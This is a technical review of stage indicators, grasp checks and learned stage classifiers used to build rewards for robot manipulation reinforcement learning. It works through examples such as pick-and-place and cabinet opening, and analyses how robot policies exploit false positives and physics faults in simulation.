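# Stage indicators from simulator state and learned stage classifiers in robot manipulation rewards

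## What a stage indicator is and what it needs to know

Many robot manipulation tasks consist of steps, or *stages*, that have to happen in order. For example, the arm approaches an object, grasps it, carries it somewhere and puts it down. A *stage indicator* is a function that returns true if the robot and its surroundings have reached a given stage, and false otherwise. Engineers use these functions to build rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves by trial and error. In a simulator, a stage indicator can be a few lines of code that read contacts and positions from the physics engine. On a real robot, sensors or a trained model have to supply this information.

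Reinforcement learning trains a *policy*, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. After every step the environment returns a *reward*, a single number, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward t steps ahead by γ^t, so later rewards count for less. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025) writes the objective as maximising the expected value of Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t), where s_t is the state at step t and a_t is the action.

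### Why one reward at the end is hard to learn from

The simplest reward is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. It is easy to write, but *Improved Learning of Robot Manipulation Tasks via Tactile Intrinsic Motivation* (2021) points out that it doesn't direct the robot towards the goal, so an untrained robot gets there only by chance. For grasping alone, *Quality Diversity under Sparse Reward and Sparse Interaction* (2023) found that even in the most favourable setting, only about 0.06% of random trajectories succeeded.

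Rewards are harder to find in longer tasks. In *First return, then explore* (2020), a simulated arm had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves. An exploration method that gives a bonus for visiting rarely seen states never found any task reward. The paper's method solved the task, but it explored by restoring saved simulator states, which is impossible in a physical setup.

Discounting adds to the difficulty by shrinking distant rewards. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) trained simulated arms with γ = 0.8, at which a reward 20 steps away keeps about 1% of its value and one 50 steps away keeps almost none. A γ of 0.995 leaves 37% after 200 steps, but raising γ helps only once some trajectory has reached the reward.

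This problem is milder now that many robot policies start from large pretrained models and already succeed some of the time, but a single success-or-failure bit is still a poor training signal. *Where Success Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained policy with a binary reward and found that training did not converge reliably when objects started in random positions, because the reward treats a barely successful attempt and an efficient one alike. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) raises the related problem that each episode yields one bit, while the policy update needs a judgement on every step.

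Dividing a task into stages lets the robot receive reward before it finishes the whole task. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) tested this with block stacking. When the robot was rewarded only for a finished stack of four blocks, the paper's method reached a median success rate of 1%. When the reward counted the blocks already in place, the method reached 91%. Success with this second reward fell to 49% for five blocks and 4% for six.

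### The semi-sparse reward

Mu and colleagues gave this kind of reward a general form. If the state s is at stage k, then

R(s) = k.

They call this reward *semi-sparse* because it rises when the robot reaches a new stage and stays flat in between. In their simulated tasks, it had only limited success within the training budget because the robot still had to reach each new stage by chance. Adding guidance within each stage is meant to address this.

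R(s) = k rewards the policy at every step for the stage it is in. With γ = 0.8, a policy that stays at stage 1 forever collects a discounted reward of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, compared with 10 at stage 2 and 15 at stage 3. Moving on is therefore always worthwhile, provided the episode continues after success. If success ends the episode, the order can reverse, because a policy that hovers at stage 2 collects 10, while one that finishes collects a single reward of 3. Subtracting a constant from the reward fixes this. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) ran a two-stage task on a real arm with a base reward of −2 per step in the first stage, −1 in the second and 0 on success, to which they added a learned score between 0 and 1. Every step short of the goal then carries a penalty.

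Stage boundaries are partly a matter of taste. *STARE-VLA* (2025) splits pick-and-place into reaching, grasping, transporting and placing. Kim and colleagues tie each step to the one object the arm is moving relative to, so opening a door becomes reaching the handle and then pulling the door to its goal position.

### A pick-and-place example

The example from here on is the pick-and-place task of Mu and colleagues, in which an arm has to pick up an object and bring it to a goal position in mid-air. Stage 0 is the approach. The robot reaches stage 1 when it has grasped the object and stage 2 when the object is at the goal. Stage 3 is success, when the object is at the goal and nothing is moving.

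The indicator for stage 3 has to include the condition for stage 2, because the arm and the object are both still before the arm first moves. A function that tested only for stillness would mark stage 3 as reached at the first time step.

| Stage reached | What the indicator reads | In a simulator | On a real arm with cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, approach | Nothing; this is the default when no other indicator is true | Not needed | Not needed |
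| 1, object grasped | Contact between each finger and the object, and the impulse at those contacts | Exact | Gripper opening and images; contact forces only if the gripper has tactile sensors |
| 2, object at the goal | Distance from the object to the goal | Exact, from the object's pose | An estimate from images, or the gripper's position computed from the joint angles for as long as the grasp holds |
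| 3, everything still | Joint velocities of the robot and velocity of the object, plus the condition for stage 2 | Exact | Joint velocities from the arm's own sensors; object velocity only as an estimate from successive images |

Most of the second column is *privileged state*, meaning quantities for which the simulator has exact values but which the robot's sensors do not provide. The exception is the arm's joint velocities, because a real robot's sensors measure the arm itself well but its surroundings poorly. Liang and colleagues use a typical robot, with one camera beside the arm, one on the wrist, and readings of joint and gripper positions. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) similarly assumes colour images and measurements such as joint angles. Extra instruments can supply some of the missing quantities, but Kim and colleagues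 list motion trackers, tactile sensors and detailed information about the target object as hard to get outside the laboratory.

"Exact" in the table describes the quantity, not the conclusion drawn from it. The simulator reports the impulse at a fingertip without error, but whether two non-zero impulses count as a grasp depends on a rule that somebody wrote.

Stage indicators can rely on privileged state when all the training happens in simulation. Mu and colleagues point out that their indicators are needed only during training, so the finished policy can run on a robot without them. *PTLD* (2026), a method for dexterous hands, similarly uses one encoder for privileged observations in simulation and another for only the observations available on the real hand. Relying on privileged state becomes a problem when the robot learns on hardware, or when somebody wants to score recordings of real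 attempts. It can also be a problem after training. In Liang and colleagues' two-stage experiment, the policy takes the current stage number as an input, so something has to supply that number whenever the robot runs.

### Three things a model can learn

A trained model can take over different parts of the signal, and the literature uses similar words for all of them.

DrS learns the reward within each stage. It uses a separate network for each stage to score how much the current state resembles those on trajectories that got past the stage, and adds this score to the semi-sparse reward, which is otherwise constant within a stage. The stage number k still comes from the simulator, so without the simulator there is no k to add the score to.

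A stage indicator can learn to recognise the stage. Kim and colleagues infer it from recent camera images. In *SARM* (2025), Chen, Yu and colleagues use both images and joint states. One network outputs a probability for each stage, and another estimates progress within the stage selected by the first. They describe DrS's dependence on full simulator states as a fundamental difference from their own work. SARM's successor, *SARM2* (2026), shares one stage estimator across tasks. It classifies stages into 21 elementary actions, with a null class for when the model is uncertain.

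A classifier can also learn only to *recognise final success*. *PAKT* (2026) uses a separate classifier for each assembly task, which takes wrist-camera images, and the reward is 1 when the classifier's output exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. This replaces only the simulator's success signal, so the reward is as sparse as before and is now also subject to the classifier's errors.

The parts combine. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, pay 1 on success and otherwise k/K + p/K, where K is the number of stages, k the inferred stage and p the estimated progress within it, from 0 to 1. With the three unfinished stages of the example, a robot halfway through stage 1 earns 1/3 + 1/6 = 0.5. One network supplies k and another p, while the success flag comes from neither. (Yang and colleagues call the network that supplies k a "stage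 discriminator". In the terms used here it is a stage estimator, and a stage discriminator is the within-stage network of DrS.)

The formula also shows that a wrong stage number can inflate the reward more than a wrong progress estimate. Designers bound the reward inside a stage so that the stage number dominates. An error in the progress estimate therefore adds at most 1/K, and only if the robot pushes the estimate to its maximum. An error in the stage number immediately adds 1/K for every stage skipped.

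### False positives and why optimisation finds them

A *false positive* is a state that the indicator or classifier accepts although the robot has not achieved the stage. In the example, the gripper might close in front of the object, which looks like a grasp from a camera behind the gripper. *Exploitation* occurs when a policy learns to reach such states because they are rewarded. This does not require intent, because training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent and a false grasp earns the same reward as a real one.

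A small calculation shows how much training can increase the share of false grasps that a classifier accepts. Common training methods penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies the starting probability of each trajectory by exp(R/β), where R is the trajectory's reward and β the strength of the penalty, and then rescales. Suppose that 5% of the initial attempts end in a real grasp, 1% in a false grasp that the classifier accepts, and 94% in neither. If both kinds of grasp earn 1, all other attempts earn 0, and β is 0.25, then after training real grasps make up 65% of attempts and false ones 13%. A test of the classifier on 100 attempts by the initial policy would have had a 37% chance of including no false grasps. If the initial attempts had instead contained 1% real grasps and 5% false ones, false grasps would make up 65% after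 training.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated arms to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, Liang and colleagues' model for scoring videos of attempts. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's completion signal instead raised success by 13.9 points and left the rate of wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. Luo and colleagues explain that an outcome becomes more frequent when it scores higher than the attempts it competes with, even if it does not score higher than success. Most of the initial policy's failures achieved little and scored low, whereas opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored well. The researchers judged every outcome from joint and contact states in the simulator, which Robometer never receives,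 so the counts do not depend on the model being tested.

The problem had barely shown up in a passive test. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer separated successes from failures with an AUROC of .850. AUROC is the probability that a random success outscores a random failure, so .5 is guessing. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, the AUROC was .539. The overall figure is an average weighted by how common each kind of failure is. It stayed high because wrong-drawer attempts were only about a sixth of the failures, and the AUROC against the rest was roughly .91.

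*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers in the training of language models. Random errors, with false-positive rate ρ⁺ and false-negative rate ρ⁻, multiply the average reward gap between right and wrong answers by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, and mostly just slow learning. A grasp classifier with random error rates of 10% and 20% would keep 70% of the gap. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger can stall or ruin training, even when they are rare at first. In one controlled experiment, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing a particular word, but the policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. These results are about text, but a camera that cannot see behind the gripper also causes repeatable errors, which a robot can learn to trigger.

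When a task has stages, a false positive also advances the robot to the next stage. In Liang and colleagues' real-arm task, the robot had to assemble a toy-kitchen meal by putting corn into a pot and then placing the lid on it. The pretrained policy often dropped the corn near the pot instead of in it. A rival reward model, RoboReward, frequently gave those attempts the maximum score, which advanced the robot to the lid stage and raised its base reward from −2 to −1 per step. After training, the policy often dropped the corn into various parts of the dish rack that held the pot, and its performance on the task had not improved.

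## Writing stage indicators from contacts, grasp checks and poses

Most stage indicators in simulation compare a few numbers from the physics engine with thresholds. The table lists the indicators that Mu and colleagues used for DrS in ManiSkill, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks with many different objects.

| Task | Stage indicator | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-and-place | Object grasped | Both fingers touch the object, with non-zero impulse at the contacts |
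| | Object at the goal | The object is less than 2.5 cm from the goal |
| | Everything still | Every robot joint is below 0.2 rad/s and the object is below 3 cm/s |
| Turn faucet | Handle moving | The handle's joint turns faster than 0.01 rad/s |
| | Handle turned | The joint angle exceeds 90% of its limit |
| Open cabinet door | Handle grasped | Both fingers touch the handle, with non-zero impulse at the contacts |
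| | Door open | The joint angle exceeds 90% of its limit |
| | Door still | The door is below 0.1 m/s and 1 rad/s |

Mu and colleagues designed only three of these eight tests, the two for grasps and the one for the moving faucet handle. The other five come from ManiSkill's existing success conditions. Adding stages to an existing task therefore mostly means writing tests for the intermediate steps, and the grasp is usually the hardest of these.

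### What counts as a grasp

A *grasp check* is a hand-written rule for inferring a grasp from which bodies touch and how hard they push on each other. It is needed because a physics engine has no variable for "grasped".

The simplest input is a *contact flag*, which is true when two bodies touch. In robosuite, a framework for simulated manipulation tasks, the `check_contact` function tests for contact between two groups of shapes. A grasp check that uses it must test each finger against the object separately and require both results to be true. If the whole gripper were one group, contact between any part of it and the object would count as a grasp.

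The DrS rule also requires an impulse (force multiplied by the time it acts), which excludes fingers that are close to the object but not pushing on it. ManiSkill starts checking two bodies for contact once the gap between them is smaller than a setting called `contact_offset`, so a pair can be among the candidate contacts without touching.

A non-zero impulse is still a very low bar. Suppose two fingers squeeze an object from the sides, each with force N. Friction can carry the object's weight only if

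2μN ≥ mg,

where μ is the friction coefficient, m the mass and g = 9.81 m/s². For a 0.5 kg object with μ = 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 4.9 N. The rule would accept a thousandth of that. A *minimum force* closes part of the gap, but the right value depends on the mass and friction of the object. Mu and colleagues' pick-and-place tests involve about 1,600 objects, and any single value would probably be too high for some of them and too low for others.

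The right minimum force for a grasp check also depends on how the gripper is controlled. ManiSkill's *Custom Robots* tutorial configures a gripper whose controller pulls each finger towards a target position like a spring with stiffness 1,000 N/m. With a target of 0, meaning fully closed, two fingers around a sheet 1 mm thick would each stop 0.5 mm short of the target and press with 0.5 N. The tutorial instead sets the target to −1 cm, which the fingers can never reach, so the force rises to 10.5 N. A grasp check with a minimum of 1 N would fail with the first setting and pass with the second, although the fingers are in the same place.

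Contact thresholds also depend on two physics engine settings. An impulse threshold has to change with the length of the simulation step, because a force of 4.9 N gives an impulse of 0.049 N·s over 10 ms but only 0.0098 N·s over 2 ms. The engine approximates contact forces iteratively, and ManiSkill recommends at least 15 iterations for accurate manipulation, so any threshold on forces computed with fewer is less reliable.

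Even a large force doesn't prove that the fingers are squeezing. If a gripper pushes both fingertips down onto the top of a box, both contacts carry plenty of force, but the gripper isn't holding the box. An *angle limit* addresses this by comparing the force on each finger with the direction in which that finger opens. In a squeeze, the object pushes the fingers apart, so the angle is small. A check with both conditions looks like this:

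```python
def grasped(left, right, min_force, max_angle):
    return all(f.force >= min_force and f.angle <= max_angle
               for f in (left, right))
```

Here `force` is the contact force between one finger and the object, and `angle` is the angle just described. ManiSkill's grasp check, `is_grasping`, has such a limit, and Mu and colleagues left it at its default. The check is a method of the robot rather than of the task, which is sensible because it depends on which parts are fingers and which way they open.

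The best angle limit depends on friction. When a gripper holds a flat-sided object from the sides, friction tilts the force on each finger by at most arctan μ, which is 27° for μ = 0.5. When the fingertips press on the top of the object and drag inwards, friction tilts the force from 90° down to arctan(1/μ), or 63°. A limit of 45° would separate these two cases, but with μ = 1 both angles are 45° and no limit separates them. If the simulator reports contact forces without friction, the angles are 0° and 90°. A good grasp on the sloping surface of a round or tapered object can also produce a large angle, and a strict limit would then reject it.

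A grasp check also depends on which contacts the reported force includes. A reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Get_actor_dof_forces shows only small forces* lists several ways to detect a grasp in the simulator Isaac Gym: force sensors on the joints, force sensors on the gripper's links, and the net contact force on each finger or on the object. A net contact force is the sum of the forces from everything a body touches, so a finger pressing on the table has one too. The net force on the object is even less informative, because the forces from two opposing fingers cancel. An object at rest has a net contact force equal to its weight whether the gripper or the table holds it up. Measuring the force between a specific finger and the object avoids both problems.

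### Lift height and hold time

Another way to confirm a grasp is to check whether the object has risen above the table, since something other than the table must then be supporting it. The Lift task in robosuite uses both kinds of evidence. Its dense reward gives up to 1 for reaching the cube, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for lifting it, and the total is then divided by 2.25. Giving a weak check a small weight limits the effect of its errors, and here a false grasp can earn only a ninth of the maximum reward.

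Lift height can also falsely indicate a grasp, because an object passes the test if it is lying on top of the fingers or if the robot has just thrown it into the air. A policy that has closed its fingers properly gets no reward for it until the object leaves the table, so lift height works better as the indicator for the next stage than as a replacement for the grasp check. The test doesn't apply to a cabinet handle, which the robot doesn't lift.

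A *hold time* requires a condition to stay true for several consecutive steps. In the pick-and-place example, if the gripper releases the object in mid-air exactly at the goal, the object takes 0.07 seconds to fall 2.5 cm. If the simulator evaluates the indicator 20 times a second, robosuite's default rate, the falling object will register as "at the goal" once or twice. A hold time of a quarter of a second would exclude this case.

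With a hold time, the indicator no longer depends only on the current state. Two identical states can receive different rewards because the object arrived earlier in one of them. The designer then has to add the elapsed time to the policy's observations, or accept a reward that those observations don't fully determine.

Habitat, a simulator with object-rearrangement tasks, avoids most of this inference. When the robot grasps an object, Habitat creates an artificial joint between them, so the simulator already has a record of whether the robot is holding the object. A separate function reports a violation if the object gets too far from the gripper. However, the joint holds the object in place, where a real robot would rely on friction, so a policy can succeed without learning to find a firm grip.

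### Distances, angles and speeds

Thresholds on poses and speeds look more objective than grasp checks, but they also measure something slightly different from what their names suggest.

"Object at the goal" measures only distance, not whether anything is holding the object there. The stillness indicator partly makes up for this, because a dropped object exceeds 3 cm/s after 3 ms and so in practice almost never counts as still. An object thrown upwards is below that speed for about 6 ms at the top of its flight, and a check every 50 ms would catch it there about one time in eight. The speed test therefore rules out many of the same cases as a required hold time, but not all of them.

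"Still" also permits some movement. An object drifting at just under 3 cm/s crosses the whole 5 cm goal region in under two seconds. The robot's joint speed limit is loose too, because a base joint turning at 0.2 rad/s moves the hand of an arm stretched out to 70 cm at 14 cm/s. While the robot is holding the object, the object's own speed is usually the stricter condition.

The cabinet door's limits are even looser. If the speed is measured at a point 20 cm from the hinge, 0.1 m/s is 29° per second. At that rate, a door with a 90° range would swing through the last tenth of it in about 0.3 seconds and count as still the whole time. "Slow" would be a more accurate name for the indicator, though the limits may be adequate for training a robot to open cabinets.

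The faucet's first indicator has the opposite problem. Its threshold of 0.01 rad/s is about half a degree per second, so it only separates movement from rest. The stage is presumably meant to show that the robot has got hold of the handle and is turning it. If the robot stops halfway through the turn, the indicator switches off, and the robot drops back to the stage it was in before it touched the faucet. Testing whether the angle has increased by a few degrees since the start would keep the credit during a pause, but also after the robot had let go, so the choice depends on whether the designer wants to reward progress or contact.

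The size of a threshold affects both what the indicator means and how fast the robot learns. Mu and colleagues tested this for the 2.5 cm limit, and their results appear below in the discussion of DrS training.

### Opening a cabinet door in 100 lines or in 7

For the cabinet task, Mu and colleagues print both the dense reward that ManiSkill's developers wrote by hand and the stage function for DrS. The dense reward has over 100 lines and more than 20 parameters to tune, and the developers say it took them over a month. The stage function has 7 lines and one parameter.

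The handwritten reward first computes how a gripper should be oriented to hold the handle, using a method that a code comment limits to horizontal and vertical handles. It then subtracts twice the average distance from the fingers to the handle, and up to 3 for a badly oriented hand. It adds up to 0.5 for the angle of the door and up to 1.5 for the speed at which the door is opening. Once the door is open enough, the speed reward becomes a penalty, because the door should now stop. The code also adds a constant 3.5 at that point, of which 1.5 makes up for the speed reward that the robot can no longer earn, since a policy could otherwise lose reward by finishing the task.

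Such a function is slow to write because each of these numbers affects the others. For example, if the reward for approaching the handle were too large compared with the reward for moving the door, the robot might do best by staying put.

The stage function leaves all of these trade-offs to a learned model. With shortened names, its core is:

```python
reached = [grasp_check(door), door_angle >= target_angle]
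for i in range(1, len(reached)):
    reached[i-1] |= reached[i]
```

The third stage is the task's own success signal, so it doesn't appear here. The comparison slightly understates the work behind the short version, because its 7 lines rely on a grasp check and a second condition that the benchmark already provides. DrS must also train a discriminator for each stage before the short function becomes a dense reward. Still, most of the month's work went into terms and parameters that the stage function doesn't need.

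The two listings also define reaching the handle differently. The handwritten reward adds a bonus of 0.5 when both fingers are within 1 cm of the handle and the point midway between the fingers lies inside it. This test is purely geometric, so an open gripper around the handle can pass. The stage function requires contact instead, but it runs the grasp check on the movable part that the handle belongs to rather than on the handle's own mesh. If that part includes the door panel, fingers pinching the edge of the door would also pass, although the written definition mentions only the handle.

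### The line that switches on earlier indicators

The loop uses `|=` ("or") to set an indicator to true if it was already true or if the next one is true. This matters because the robot has to let go of the handle at some point. When it does so with the door open, the grasp check becomes false while the door indicator stays true. Without the loop, if the stage number is the count of true indicators, it falls from 2 to 1, and the robot loses reward for correctly releasing the handle. With the loop, the door indicator sets the grasp indicator back to true, so the count stays at 2.

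This loop works for two indicators but can undercount when there are three or more. Suppose only the last of three indicators is true. The loop first compares the first with the second and changes nothing, because both are false. It then compares the second with the third and switches the second on. The first stays off because the loop has already passed it, so the count is 2 instead of 3. Running the loop from the end to the beginning fixes this. Another option is to skip the loop and use the position of the last true indicator as the stage number.

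The loop has no memory, so if the door swings shut again, both indicators switch off and the robot returns to stage 0. Designers usually want this, because otherwise the robot could earn the reward for later stages without keeping the door open.

The line also builds in the assumption that a robot at a later stage no longer needs the earlier ones. It gives credit for a grasp whenever the door is open, however the robot opened it. Mu and colleagues removed single-door cabinets from their tasks because a robot could open them by kicking the side of the door, a kind of shortcut covered in the next section.

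### Hands with more than two fingers

A two-finger gripper has one obvious way to hold an object, but a hand with four or five fingers has many, and a rule that requires every finger to touch would reject most of them. Three papers from 2026 handle this in different ways. They use contacts and distances mainly in dense rewards, which raises the question of which gives better guidance.

Shukla, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Catch It All!*, compared them directly. They trained a humanoid robot's hand to catch thrown objects. Their contact reward depends on the number of fingers touching the object. It is 0.1 for one finger, 0.3 for two and 0.7 for three or more, with another 0.3 if the palm also touches and at least two fingers do. Their alternative is

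exp(−10(d − r)),

where d is the distance in metres from the centre of the object to the fingertip farthest away, and r is the object's approximate radius. The reward is 1 when the farthest fingertip is at the surface, 0.90 when it is 1 cm away and 0.37 at 10 cm. Every variant also included a reward for bringing the palm close to the object. The researchers trained the policies in Isaac Gym and tested them again in MuJoCo, a different physics engine. The table gives the percentage of successful catches.

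| Reward | Isaac Gym, underhand | Isaac Gym, overhand | MuJoCo, underhand | MuJoCo, overhand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palm distance only | 73.8 | 58.5 | 16.2 | 8.2 |
| Time in the hand | 17.1 | 31.2 | 18.0 | 10.2 |
| Contacts | 9.0 | 22.9 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| Fingertip distance | 79.5 | 60.0 | 81.6 | 22.1 |
| Fingertip distance and contacts | 33.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 1.1 |

The contact reward alone performed worst, except on overhand catches in MuJoCo, where combining it with fingertip distance was worse still. This is probably partly because the contact reward stays at zero until something touches the object, and a catch leaves little time for that to happen by chance. That can't be the whole explanation, because the combined reward also provides guidance before contact. The combination halves the usual weight on fingertip distance, but a policy with no fingertip reward at all still caught 73.8%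 of underhand throws in Isaac Gym, so adding the contact reward seems to have hurt performance. A policy might have learned to touch the object without closing the hand around it, although Shukla and colleagues don't report a cause.

The comparison is weak evidence about using contacts to decide whether a stage is complete, because a dense reward has to guide the robot before it succeeds, while a stage indicator only has to correctly detect whether it has succeeded. Fingertip distance would be a poor indicator because a hand can surround an object without touching it.

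The table also shows that judging a reward only in its training simulator can be misleading. Palm distance alone performed nearly as well as the best reward there, but its underhand success fell to 16.2% in MuJoCo, while fingertip distance stayed above 80%.

*ETac* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rewards contact area to prevent slipping. It simulates a hand with tactile skin, represented by up to 1,000 points, and trains the hand to grasp objects without a camera. The contact reward increases with the share of points that touch the object and with the number of hand parts in contact, such as the palm and finger segments. A large contact area is reasonable evidence of a firm grip on a can or an egg, but the reward would undervalue a good pinch between two fingertips.

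Xu and colleagues define their stages by distance rather than contact. They describe the lifting reward as starting once the hand has established a grasp, but in the formula it starts when the hand is within 0.12 of the object and the distances from all fingertips to the object add up to at most 0.25. For five fingers, that is an average of at most 0.05 each, or 5 cm if the unit is metres. The condition therefore detects a hand in position to grasp, whether or not it is touching anything. The final success test does include contact, but a single point is enough. The reward relies mostly on the test's other condition, that the object is within 0.03 of its target height, and on a penalty if the object falls after the hand has lifted it.

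*HANDFUL* (Foong, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between fingers because its robot holds one object while using the same hand for something else, such as pressing a button or picking up a second object. It divides the contact points of a four-fingered hand into active and inactive. The reward for the active points is the average of exp(−λd), where d is a point's distance from the object and λ sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. The penalty for inactive fingers is their total contact force, up to a maximum. The fingers swap roles for the second step.

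Separating the fingers raised success only from 66.7% to 69.9% when the second step was pushing an object, but from 0% to 76.5% when the robot had to pick up a second object. An ordinary grasp check would have accepted the grasps both with and without the separation. Whether a grasp should count as a completed stage can therefore depend on what the robot has to do next.

Foong and colleagues also trained a single policy on the whole task, switching the reward from the first step to the second at a fixed time. This version never succeeded on three of the five tasks, and they observed that it often pursued the second goal without having learned a stable grasp. Training both steps together may account for part of the failure, but a fixed switching time is clearly a weak substitute for a stage indicator, since the robot is rewarded for the second step whether or not it has completed the first.

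Their tasks also break the assumption behind the loop in the cabinet code. A robot can let go of a cabinet once it is open, but a task such as holding a block while pressing a button requires it to keep its grip. In 27 of 75 trials on a real arm, the robot completed the second step but failed to hold the block until the end. A stage function that treated the second step as proof of the first would have counted all 27 as successes. Foong and colleagues avoid this by running every simulated episode to its full length and checking both conditions at the last step.

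## How policies satisfy a simulator check without doing the task

When a policy earns the reward for a stage it hasn't achieved, either the check or the physics engine is at fault. A weak check accepts a state that a real robot could also reach but that isn't what the designer meant by the stage. A physics fault lets the simulated robot reach a state that a real robot can't, and even a well-written check will accept it. A stricter condition can fix a weak check, but not a physics fault such as simulated fingers passing through an object.

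### Checks that accept too much

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. They counted the brick as grasped if it was at least 3 cm above the table, which they considered possible only if the arm was holding it. But while they were designing the reward, the arm learned to flip the brick because the grasp reward used the wrong reference point on it.

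A standard Duplo brick is 6.4 cm long, so if the check measures the height of one end, a policy can pass by standing the brick on its other end, which raises the measured point to more than twice the threshold. Measuring the centre has the same problem, because the centre of an upright brick is 3.2 cm above the table. A check on the brick's lowest point would reject the upright brick.

Mu and colleagues removed single-door cabinets from their tasks. A policy readily learned from sparse rewards to kick the door open, which presumably made these cabinets useless for comparing dense rewards. Whether the kick is an exploit depends on what the designer wants. The final check is correct because the door is open, but the stage function also credits a grasp of the handle, which is a false positive. If kicking is unacceptable, for example because it would damage a real cabinet, the designer must add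 a condition on how the door opened, such as a limit on contact with anything except the handle.

A check can also be right about the current stage and still reward the wrong behaviour. Popov and colleagues found that their rewards for reaching and grasping sometimes produced a grasp from which the arm couldn't stack the brick. The arm was holding the brick, so a stricter test for holding it would not have helped.

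A policy could plausibly pass a grasp check by pinning an object to the table, though this exploit has not been documented. Suppose a gripper closes on the upper half of a ball, where the contact forces tilt 30° from the direction in which the fingers open. Both fingers press on the ball, so a grasp check with an angle limit of 45° accepts the contact. But with a friction coefficient of 0.5, friction can only compensate for a tilt of up to 27°, so the fingers slide off over the top when the arm rises. Until then, the gripper presses the ball against the table and the check passes at every step.

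### Faults in the physics

Iqbal, Tremblay and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Sim-to-Real Directional Semantic Grasping*, trained a policy to grasp a particular object from a particular direction, using images from a wrist camera. The robot made five moves, then tried to grasp and lift the object, and received a positive reward if the gripper was still holding it after the lift. This check is fairly strong because the simulated object rises only if the fingertips press on it hard enough.

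The policy nevertheless learned to press the gripper down on top of the object until the gripper snapped into place around it. The lift then worked normally, and the check correctly detected that the gripper was holding the object. Real objects are rigid and would have blocked the fingers. The policy's training data was a fixed set of grasps that a partly random policy had collected by moving towards the object, so the snap must have occurred there by chance before the trained policy learned to repeat it.

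Errors in simulated physics can also hurt the policy. In the same experiments, the simulated gripper tended to slip off the curved surface of a soup can because the simulated friction was too low. Grasping the can from above worked better on the real robot.

Weak grasps can succeed in simulation if the friction is set too high. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2025), a paper from ByteDance's Seed research team on five-fingered hands, describes tabletop grasping policies that frequently exploit unrealistic friction and settle on precarious two-finger pinches. The paper gives this as a general reason for changing its training setup, which is weaker evidence than a description of a particular failure. Two fingers holding a 0.5 kg object must each press with 4.9 N if the friction coefficient is 0.5, but with only half that if the simulator sets it to 1. A policy that squeezes with 3 N would therefore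 succeed in the simulator and drop the object on hardware.

Physics faults can also change the result of a success check when nobody is training a policy against it. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited contact errors in five simulated benchmarks. In a task where the robot puts a can into a basket, the physics engine PhysX sometimes reported an overlap of about 2 cm between the can and the basket wall when they weren't touching. It corrected this false overlap within one 4 ms step, which threw the can out at several metres per second.

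These ejections often turned a correct placement into a failure, but 16 of one policy's 67 successes on the task also contained one, since the can may land back in the basket. Zhou and colleagues also found objects that stuck to an open gripper, which could pass a lift-height test without being grasped. They audited finished policies, so these cases aren't evidence of exploitation. But if a policy in training could trigger an ejection by pressing an object against a thin wall, a reward for reaching a distant goal might well teach it to throw objects that way.

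### When it pays to keep a false grasp

A policy can get stuck at a false positive that is worth less than the real task if staying there has a higher expected return than moving from there to the real task. The pinned ball example shows how this depends on the discount factor.

As an illustration, suppose that the episode never ends and that the gripper has already pinned the ball. The grasp check accepts this, so the policy earns 1 per step for as long as it stays there. To do the real task, the robot has to let go and grasp the ball properly, which takes 5 steps at a reward of 0. It then carries the ball for 10 steps at a reward of 1, and after that earns 3 per step for a ball that is at the goal and still. (The brief stage with a reward of 2 is left out.) The two options are worth

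pinning: 1/(1 − γ)

real task: γ⁵(1 − γ¹⁰)/(1 − γ) + 3γ¹⁵/(1 − γ).

| | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep pinning the ball | 5 | 100 |
| Let go and do the task | 2.0 | 267 |

At γ = 0.8, the value used for DrS, continuing to pin gives a higher return than doing the real task, even though the real task eventually yields three times as much reward per step. The two returns are equal at a γ of about 0.90. A time limit has a similar effect to a low γ. Even without discounting, pinning gives the higher return if fewer than 18 steps remain.

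The result also depends on where the policy starts. If the gripper starts above the ball, and pinning takes the same 5 steps as a proper grasp, then at γ = 0.8 pinning is worth 1.6 and the real task is worth 2.0, so the best policy would never pin the ball. A policy in training can still get stuck, because it may pin the ball by accident before it has learned to grasp, and from then on every attempt to let go lowers its reward.

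Raising γ makes a false positive in an early stage less attractive but doesn't remove it. At γ = 0.99 the pin still earns a discounted return of 100, and a policy that has never carried a ball to the goal has no experience of the larger reward. A false positive in the last stage is worse, because if a trick earned 3 per step straight away, no discount factor would make the slower, genuine solution better. Correcting the grasp check works at any γ, because the pin then earns nothing and the policy loses no reward by letting go.

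The same arithmetic can stop a policy from finishing the task even when the check is accurate. Popov and colleagues observed an arm that held on to its brick instead of stacking it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before receiving the stacking reward. This may be because a Duplo brick is 1.9 cm high, so lowering the upper brick into place takes even its centre slightly below the 3 cm threshold for a grasp.

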